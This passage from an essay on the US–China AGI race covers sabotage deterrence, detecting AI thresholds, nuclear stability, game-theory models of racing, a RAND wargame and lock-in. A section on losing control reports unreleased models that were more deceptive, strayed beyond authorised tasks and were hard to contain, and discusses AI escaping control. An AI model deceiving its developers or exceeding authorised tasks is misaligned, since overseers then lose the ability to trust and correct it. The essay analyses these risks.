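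In a race, though, a delay can be enough. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, it falls three months behind. It would probably retaliate, and if it delayed its rival by six months too, it would regain its three-month lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see this kind of mutual slowdown as an advantage of deterrence over racing. But they don't think it could halt progress permanently, and they warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

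It is also unclear whether a government would go through with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that governments may be too slow to develop the methods. Wildeford and Delaney are also sceptical in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the two questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the countries were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn those months into an enormous gap.

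Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance of a delay of at least six months. On his figures, the chance of that delay is actually 42%, the product of the first two steps, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that a leader would be unwise to ignore sabotage, even though it would also be unwise for a follower to rely on it.

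### How a rival would know when to act

The definition of AGI matters for whether rivals could stop a leader, because a country can't respond to a threshold it can't observe. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that threatening sabotage over a "vacuous" threshold such as AGI would not work. They would set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with full autonomy.

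| Where the line is | What a rival would have to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks | How well the leader's best private system does on a broad set of tests | Nobody agrees on the tests, and the rival can't run them |
| AI that does all AI research | How much of the work inside the laboratory people still do | The change is gradual and happens on the same chips as ordinary work |
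| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | Whether machines run the mines, power plants and chip factories | Easier to see, but probably too late to stop |
| A limit on the computing power in one place | How many advanced chips a data centre has | Visible early, but the limit would also stop a lot of harmless work |

A ban on fully automated research targets the right danger, because a lead might start to compound once research is fully automated. But MIRI argues that such a ban leaves almost no time to react, because the same AI that writes ordinary software can quickly switch to improving AI. A country could also approach full automation in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. For example, as AI took on more of Anthropic's research during 2026, it would have been hard to pick the day when a foreign government should have acted.

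METR had Anthropic's permission and internal data, but could still estimate the recent speedup there only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, so it would probably find a rival's speedup even harder to estimate.

A rival might count chips and data centres instead, which are easier to see. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these counts can mislead in both directions. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or a laboratory might find a much better algorithm without buying more hardware, and its rivals might not notice. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. If a government believes that missing a breakthrough would be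 fatal, it may strike on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may decide to strike first. A spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

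Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The example is only partly convincing, because outsiders might not notice when AI took over a laboratory's research, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

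### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

If the leading country could safely disarm its nuclear rivals, they would have no good way to strike back, and it could come to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja, like Aschenbrenner, think a country with sole control of superintelligence might do this.

James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A rival can also add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

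Disabling every warhead in a large arsenal would be difficult. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average, about six would survive, and the chance of disabling all of them would be only about one in 400. A cyberattack on a shared command system might disable every warhead at once, but it might also fail completely, and the attacker couldn't be sure beforehand. Fearon's argument shows why a leader would have to be extraordinarily confident to try, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence could never find a way.

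However, nuclear weapons protect a country only against threats serious enough that it might believably use them. The Soviet Union's behaviour during the American monopoly suggests that a nuclear threat does little in smaller disputes. A follower with a secure arsenal could avoid conquest even as the leader's economy grew to a hundred times the size of its own.

Beliefs could also cause a war even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do. If a government wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might attack while it still could. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to avoid this. Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors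 neglect safety and security to go faster. Kreps's remedy would also depend on openness, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest there would be little of it.

### The race as a game

RAND researchers have used game theory to study when two countries would race even though both would prefer not to. In the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses between careful development and acceleration, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. The result depends on four quantities:

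- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that builds it first.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, which can still adopt it.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost to both countries of the extra danger if either accelerates.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus the cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

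(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 60, or 18.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for that country, 42 for the other | 58 for that country, 22 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does, so both accelerate and get 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both were careful. When *c* is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate. They could reach the better outcome, in which both are careful, if each could verify what the other was doing.

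Cooperation is therefore easier if acceleration is very dangerous, if it hardly improves a country's chance of being first, or if being second is nearly as good as being first. The last condition depends on how fast followers catch up. If a follower can match the leader in three months and little happens in the meantime, *A* and *B* are close and there is little reason to race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Let *p* be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. Let *C* be what each country earns in such a round if both are careful, and *F* what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country has to stick with one strategy, mutual care is stable when

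((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

With *c* at 10, the second bracket is 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to yield only about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 8 more. So an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI seems closer. The threat of permanent acceleration can also sustain an agreement if the countries can respond to each other's past choices. This requires that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that mutual care yields more than mutual acceleration in the meantime.

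The model can't be used to test whether the first country would gain much, because *A* and *B* are inputs. It defines AGI as a sudden break from existing AI, which makes a large prize more plausible from the start. It also assumes that both countries agree on the dangers and that the full cost arises whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. If the cost arose only when an accelerating country won, care would be the best choice even against a racing rival, provided the danger was great enough (*c* above 90 in the example).

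*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the possible choices. In its simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

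### What players did in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised an imaginary American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for government support after its system crossed a performance threshold that the company called AGI.

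The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving laboratories access to classified data.

Players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Those who thought the first country would gain a large advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that would help American companies but make a crisis with China more likely. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

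Six role-playing sessions are poor evidence of what a real government would do, but they suggest how the race claim could become partly self-fulfilling. If leaders in both countries believe that being first brings lasting power, they will act as though the gap between *A* and *B* is large, even if it turns out to be small.

### Losing control of the lead

A country benefits from its best AI only if it can control that AI. The fastest way to gain a large lead is to have AI design its own successors, but this risks losing control because people would supervise very little of the work. Delaney points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China as well as the United States. China might therefore sabotage an American project even if it trusted American intentions.

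This had become a practical problem by autumn 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, Axios reported that the two companies' unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

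Models that a country doesn't know how to control add less to its lead than their test scores imply. Suppose a country's best system is six months ahead of its rival's, but the country trusts only systems that are four months older. If the rival trusts its own best system, the usable lead is two months. A more reckless rival may not benefit from this, because it would also be relying on AI that it didn't know how to control.

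Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic acknowledged to Axios, because a laboratory can still lose control of a system it uses only internally. But it gives up little ground in the race. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer, and other American companies kept releasing models. Stopping the training of stronger models would give up much more ground.

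A leader can use its lead to slow down and make its AI safe, but doing so shrinks the lead. If it doesn't slow down, it may build something it can't control. How long it can pause and stay ahead depends on how long the follower needs to catch up, which in Gan's model can be longer than the follower's lag if the follower mostly copies. But a leader rarely knows its rival's true position, so it can't safely pause for that long.

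A joint slowdown would let the leader gain time without giving up its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would push countries towards a slowdown enforced by inspections. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals build, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace.

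Resilience might also decide who is ahead later, as Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. This is plausible if AI causes frequent disruptions that countries can survive, but resilience would not help in a catastrophe that no country survives.

### Could AGI make a lead permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed argument that some institution could last almost indefinitely. By lock-in they mean that some feature of the world, such as which values govern it, becomes extremely hard to change. They argue that this would be technically possible with AGI, not that it is likely or desirable. The argument goes roughly like this:

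1. An institution can store its goals almost perfectly. Computers can keep many copies of the same information, compare them and repair errors, so the text of a constitution need never change.
2. It can preserve what its founders meant. Words are ambiguous, but the institution could keep AI systems that understand the founders' intentions and consult them about new cases. If scientists learned to simulate human brains, it could even consult copies of the founders.
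3. AGI can do the institution's work. It would no longer depend on successors who might change their minds, or on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.
4. The institution can stop its AI from drifting away from the goals. It could reset systems to earlier versions and have many of them check each important decision.
5. It can survive disasters by spreading copies of itself over great distances.
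6. If it also has enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, nothing else on earth could remove it. It might then last for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

The strongest part of the argument is its explanation of why past regimes are a poor guide. Even the most durable dictatorships relied on people who aged, died, disagreed or rebelled. An AI workforce that kept following its instructions indefinitely would remove those weaknesses.

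But the sixth step assumes much of what supporters of the race claim have to prove. A country a few months ahead of a nuclear-armed rival doesn't have the power to defeat every challenger. It would first have to get through the period when sabotage, copying and nuclear retaliation were still possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider a route in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution together. That would avoid much of the fighting, but other powers would be unlikely to agree to one country's permanent supremacy. They would be more likely to lock in a division of power that protected them.

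The third and fourth steps require AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it. If a system's goals are subtly different, perfect copies will have the same flaw and may all fail to detect it. Using several kinds of AI to check each other would help, provided they didn't share that flaw. Developers can't yet guarantee such reliability over a few months, let alone a million years, as the models shelved and withheld in 2026 show.

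Resetting AI to an earlier version also has a drawback, because the system loses some of what it has learned. A rival that let its AI keep learning could gradually overtake an institution that didn't. An institution could therefore safely be this rigid only after it had dealt with its competitors, or after all of them had agreed to the same restrictions.

The leading country would also have to decide what to make permanent. A democracy might lock in very little, such as a ban on conquest and a right to change everything else. Its institutions could then last while its lead over other countries disappeared. Davidson's idea of claiming most of the energy in space would preserve an economic lead more directly, but other countries would have good reason to resist while they still could.
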